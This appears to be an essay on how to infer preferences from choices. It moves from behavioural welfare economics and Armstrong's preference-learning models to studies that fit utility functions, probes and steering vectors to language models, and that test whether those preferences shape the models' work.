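According to Bernheim and Rangel, no other rule that never overrules a choice makes finer distinctions than theirs. But a single strange choice can leave two options unranked. If Marta once takes $2 instead of the mug because she misheard the offer, the rule stops ranking the mug above $2. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule is "not universally discerning" and suggest refining it. One way to do this is to leave out choices that are clearly mistakes. For example, Infante and colleagues mention that people often fail to find the cheapest energy supplier when the tariffs are complicated, though every supplier sells the same product. Nobody would conclude that these people might prefer to pay more, but we need information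 beyond the choices themselves to justify leaving them out.

### Letting people judge their own preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes taking that extra information from the person's own thinking. He starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect, such as whether the person is rich or poor. Some preferences are about other preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by envy. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, summarises the plan as sorting preferences into levels and combining them from the top down. The higher preferences adjust the procedure for the lower ones, and the result is a single utility function.

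Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one on the floor, and a cube on the floor to one in the egg bin, each with a strength of 12. It prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with a strength of 20. These preferences agree on the order of the three outcomes but not on the distances between them, since the first two strengths add up to 24.

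Simply giving each preference its own score and adding up the scores does not work well. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then adding a preference for A over C would widen the gap between A and C, even though the first two preferences already imply it. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* suggests choosing utilities so that the gap between each pair comes as close as possible to the strength w of the preference. The squared error for each preference is multiplied by w, so strong preferences count for more. If the cube bin lies x above the floor and the egg bin lies x below it, the quantity to minimise is

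20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)².

The minimum is at x ≈ 10.46. The robot cares less about eggs, and the corresponding strengths are 17, 9 and 9, which give about 8.60.

We next account for the robot's preferences about its preferences. One of these, with a strength of 1, is that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each strength for cubes by 1 and raises each strength for eggs by 1. Repeating the calculation gives values of about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs. If the preference for treating them alike had a strength of 1.5, the two values would be equal.

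Another higher preference, with a strength of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. It removes two weaker preferences about the conveyor belt, which would otherwise produce a strange result. The robot dislikes it when an egg moves along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The method has to put both on the same scale, so it gives each unconnected group of outcomes the same average utility. An egg at the start of the belt then gets a utility of 2, while an egg on the floor gets 0. This would give the robot a reason to put eggs back on the belt, although it never had such a preference. Armstrong doesn't defend these values, and in his example the robot's higher preference happens to delete them, but a person might have no higher preference that does the same.

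The robot could also have preferences about the method itself. For example, each strength is an average because the robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, and the robot might want to give less weight to preferences that vary a lot. Subtracting the standard deviation from each strength changes the two values to 9 and 8.40. The stronger this preference is relative to a default weight for the standard method, the further the final utility function moves towards these values. The designer has to set the default, so the final utility function does not depend only on the robot's own preferences.

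The formula also uses the strength of each preference both as the size of a gap and as the importance of getting that gap right. Armstrong thinks the two generally go together in people. But Jonas is completely sure that he prefers 5.01 euros to 5 euros, and he hardly cares about the difference. For his three flats, the formula gives more weight to his strongest preference, so it puts A 3.33 above B. That is closer to the 4 he stated than the Hodge decomposition's 2, but the ranking is still A, C, B.

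### Values or errors of reasoning?

Armstrong examines the person's thinking because he doubts behaviour alone can reveal what someone values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person as a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

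Suppose Marta books Greece whenever she can. She may love Greece and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate Greece and always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may value nothing and book Greece by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, some planner, meaning a way of turning values into choices, produces exactly the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what Marta would do in every situation, so more observations don't help. Someone who tried to help her without knowing anything about her planner could not rule out doing at least half as much damage, by her own values, as the worst possible policy.

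When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help here. Reversing Marta's values and her planner takes only two minus signs, so the theory that she hates Greece and always chooses badly is about as simple as the sensible one. The theory that she acts by reflex may be even simpler, because it only has to describe what she does. A sensible theory has to explain how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

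The proof requires a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are much more complex than the simplest ones, which they support mostly with informal arguments. The objection about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture, because we can't use simplicity to establish a ranking if we can't use it to determine whether Marta loves Greece or hates it.

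Each of the four methods avoids the problem by making an assumption about the planner. A random-utility model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not. Bernheim and Rangel assume that choosing something consistently is a sign that it is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an observer can identify a fully rational person's reward function by designing the right series of tasks, and that some of the assumptions about rationality can be relaxed. It also points out that people can say what they want. Asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it for several days to teach a machine by example. The theorem still applies to speech, since a person could in principle always say the opposite of what she wants, but it seems safe to assume that most people do not.

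Other replies describe the planner in more detail. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, 2015) presents models that infer people's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In an experiment, people shown the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic errors, and seemed to allow for these errors when judging what the chooser wanted.

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that under certain conditions an observer can identify exact preferences from people who do not decide optimally. They study choices between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. At that threshold, the doctor considers a 20 per cent chance of missing an illness as bad as an 80 per cent chance of treating someone needlessly, so a missed illness must be four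 times as bad to them as a needless treatment. Uncertain decisions reveal more about this trade-off than certain ones, because a doctor who was sure of every diagnosis would treat all the sick patients and no others, however bad they considered each mistake. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it still assumes that the doctor is trying to avoid both mistakes, but it does show that fairly modest assumptions can be enough to identify preferences.

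Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and hope that a few of them would let a learner work out the rest.

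### A rational agent inside the person

Calling a choice an error requires a standard to compare it with. Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that prevents the agent from getting what it wants. Economists describe the shell in detail but assume the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology.

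Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of ordering seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But we can't tell from this whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake, just as we can't tell from the mug experiment whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. The energy tariff case is different because everyone can agree that paying less for the same product is better.

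They find a similar difficulty in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who discuss a cafeteria where customers' choices depend on how the food is displayed. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the manager cannot give customers what they would choose on their own, because the customers have no well-formed preferences apart from the display. Yet Sunstein and Thaler also want planners to make people better off as judged by the people themselves. If the customers' judgment changes with the display, it is unclear which judgment the manager should follow.

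Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique of what Sugden calls the "New Consensus" in behavioural welfare economics. But it does not apply equally to the four methods. It applies to a random-utility model if we regard the fitted utilities as what Jonas really wants and the errors as interference. We can use the Hodge decomposition merely to summarise his statements, without assuming that he has a hidden ranking. Armstrong's method is meant to construct a utility function from conflicting preferences, so it does not need one to exist already, but this leaves no original to check the result against.

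Bernheim had already argued in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that defining welfare directly by choice avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. This seems a good defence of the basic rule, which requires no assumptions about Marta's mind and leaves the mug and $5 unranked. The defence is weaker once someone refines the rule by discarding some choices as mistakes. Discarding them is easy to justify for the energy tariffs, but in the mug experiment we would again have to know which answer is the mistake.

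Infante and colleagues also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman for endorsing purification. After he responded, they acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they describe. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more general defence of purification. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying Marta's preferences means asking what they would be if they were coherent, which doesn't require imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

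This answers the objection about psychology, but coherence alone does not tell Marta which snack to order. She could become coherent by always choosing the apple or by always choosing the Mars bar. We could ask which of her choices she stands by, and Armstrong's method gives such judgments a formal role, but they can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of Allais's problem, in which some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. A change of mind after a good argument may be an improvement, but if Marta would have been equally persuaded by an argument for the opposite answer, her considered judgment depends on which argument she happened to hear.

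## Utility functions fitted to language models

A language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words come next, doesn't remember its earlier answers unless someone supplies the earlier conversation. Researchers can therefore ask it to compare thousands of pairs of outcomes, and repeat each question as often as they like without it copying a remembered answer, as a person might. They can then check whether a single ranking fits the answers.

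Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many smaller ones. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. In each question, they described two outcomes labelled A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only one letter.

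The researchers asked models about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They chose the first pairs at random, then mainly picked pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions so far. Models sometimes favour one label regardless of which outcome it stands for, so the researchers collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order. They then fitted a random-utility model like Thurstone's, except that each outcome's utility has its own spread as well as its own average.

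### Better fits in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by scale, which they measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, they also applied their method to random answers to show what chance alone would produce.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: average share of answers that favour the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
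| Transitivity: logarithm of the probability that three outcomes form a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |
| Fit: share of new pairs for which the utilities predict the majority answer | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Random answers score above 50 per cent on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to do better on all three measures. Cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, and the correlation between MMLU scores and the accuracy of the fit was 0.76.

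The test of expected utility is more demanding. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the gaps between utilities from choices among lotteries, whereas Thurstone's method derives them from how consistently the model chooses one outcome over another, so the two may disagree. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has −0.4. An even chance of either should have a utility of 0.3, and if the model's choices give it 0.4, the error is 0.1. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.87. For events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, the correlation was −0.68. A model with a small average error may still violate independence, because violations like Allais's may appear only at particular combinations of prizes and probabilities.

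### How much disorder a good fit can hide

The outcomes in this experiment differ enormously, so most comparisons are easy. Suppose the 500 outcomes fall into ten groups of 50, from disasters to great benefits, and a model always prefers the outcome from the better group. Suppose also that it has no ranking within each group. A single coin toss determined its choice for each pair, and it makes the same choice every time.

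Only 9.8 per cent of all pairs lie within a group, so a fitted utility function would still predict about 95 per cent of new answers. Only about 0.2 per cent of all triples would form a cycle, because a cycle requires three outcomes from the same group. The model would also give every answer with complete confidence. It would do better than GPT-4o on all three measures in the table, although its choices among similar outcomes would be arbitrary. The results are therefore strong evidence of a rough order but much weaker evidence of a ranking that covers every pair.

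Forced choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was labelled A. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as indifference. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict other choices better when such answers are counted as a 50–50 split.

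But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. The small-improvement argument suggests testing this by raising the sum from $3,000 to $3,100. If GPT-4o is indifferent, it should now choose the money in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, it may have a gap, or it may be insensitive to such a small difference. The fitting procedure treats all these cases alike and moves the two utilities closer together.

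*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for treating a model's choices as stable preferences. One is label invariance, which requires that an option's utility not depend on the letter attached to it. A model that always answers "A" violates this condition, even if averaging over both orders of the options removes the violation from the data. Another is menu adherence, which requires that the model give no probability to replies other than the options offered. A researcher looking for pairs of options that a model can't rank might want to allow other replies, since "I can't compare these" would reveal such a pair.

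### Wording and context

Averaging can also hide the effects of wording, as it does when researchers pool both versions of the disease problem. Mazeika and colleagues checked for some of these effects by fitting separate utilities under different conditions. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels, rephrased the question and placed it after long stretches of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across these conditions for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, which is good evidence that the answers don't merely reflect surface details. However, replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" is a much milder change than describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The correlation over 500 very different outcomes can also be high even if many similar outcomes switch order.

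Different ways of asking can also produce conflicting answers. From the fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. People show a similar conflict when they choose one bet but set a higher price on another. In both cases, we would need a further reason to treat either answer as the real ranking.

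The descriptions of the outcomes are also incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model might assign a low utility to "cancer has been cured" because it assumes it has already happened. Two models that make different assumptions could therefore rank the same sentences differently without disagreeing about any fully described outcome. A fit to 500 outcomes also does not show that their order would stay the same if researchers added others.

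### More than one ranking

Choices among similar items are a harder test. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items and asked about every pair in each set, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. Depending on the set, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life.

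The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Any model with one ranking and the same kind of random error for every item meets this condition. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than sampling error could explain. They remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so changes in the prompt cannot fully explain them.

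This does not rule out every model with a single ranking. Suppose the perceived utilities of A and B hardly vary, but C's varies widely. A model could choose A over B 98 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and A over C only 69 per cent. These choices violate the condition, yet the model's average utilities still rank A first and C last. Mazeika and colleagues' method allows the spread to differ between outcomes.

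A cycle of majorities is harder to explain as random error. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If these majorities are not due to chance, they cannot come from a single ranking with independent errors.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings and that each answer comes from one of them, much as Jonas's ranking of flats might change from day to day. They fitted up to five rankings to each set of answers and calculated the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if two split it 90 to 10.

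| Model | People in the car's path | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

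Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the four tasks, so models do not always need several. The highest estimates of the number of rankings are unreliable, because the method recovered up to four rankings well on simulated data but did worse with five. In most cases, several rankings predicted the answers for pairs the researchers had held back at least as well as one ranking did, and the gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas. But errors correlated across items could produce similar patterns, and the researchers have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

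The factual tasks show that a model can produce more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver 41st out of 50 in its most heavily weighted ranking of cities by population, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. A city has only one population, so the difference reflects confusion. We cannot tell from the same analysis of the car dilemmas whether a model combines several moral outlooks or is confused about some of the people.

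### A direction that predicts and changes choices

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers, and a utility function fitted to answers might only describe them. Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict each outcome's utility. Their predictions were close to chance in the smallest model compared, which had about a billion parameters, but nearly matched the fitted utilities in the largest, which had 70 billion.

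*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to choices between tasks rather than states of the world. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a set of 6,000 that included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

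The probe might be detecting some ordinary feature of the tasks, just as price predicts Marta's booking if she always takes the cheapest holiday. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained similar probes on a separate model that encodes the content of a text, and these predicted the utilities less well.

They also intervened on the activations in Gemma. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector. They added this vector while the model processed the first task's words and subtracted it while the model processed the second's. From the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of settings after seeing the results, but this can hardly explain so large a difference.

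This supports a claim about mechanism that choices alone could not support, because a direction inside Gemma both predicts its choices and can change them. It doesn't show how much Gemma's choices depend on that direction without intervention, and the researchers report the intervention on choices only for Gemma, not Qwen.

### Rankings that depend on the persona

The value the preference vector assigns to a task depends on the model's instructions. When the researchers added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed, and these changes closely matched the changes in the model's choices. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on average, but when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The scores from the probe on the text-encoding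 model did not show this reversal.

The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. Predictions from a probe trained only on the assistant had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's utilities. This was better than using the assistant's own utilities as the prediction, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Adding and subtracting the vector also controlled the choices of all six characters the researchers tested. The characters therefore seem to share part of the mechanism for evaluating tasks but rank tasks differently. This resembles a stored formula that takes the character as one of its inputs.

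The default assistant's ranking might be the model's own even if the model ranks outcomes differently when it plays other characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that persist across all characters and found no clear sign of them. Further training can also change the default ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 comparisons by a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

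### Preferences that do not affect the work

A ranking might fit a model's answers but have little influence on anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were saving the lives of various animals or of people from various countries and religions. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices.

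The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the sponsor had offered.

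The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the outcome made no detectable difference. Larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than offering nothing.

This result alone would not prove much, because a perfect utility maximiser that loses nothing by making an effort would do its best for any outcome it considers better than nothing. But the models were not already doing their best. When the researchers stressed the importance of a good performance, the models' work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. What the sponsor would fund also affected the work, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no stated cause.

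Mazeika and colleagues reported that utilities also predict answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where models still choose between outcomes but aren't given a list. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The fitted utilities therefore seem to describe what models choose or recommend better than how hard they work for it. Zhou and Ackerman caution that preferences might still guide behaviour in settings they did not test, and that they left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.
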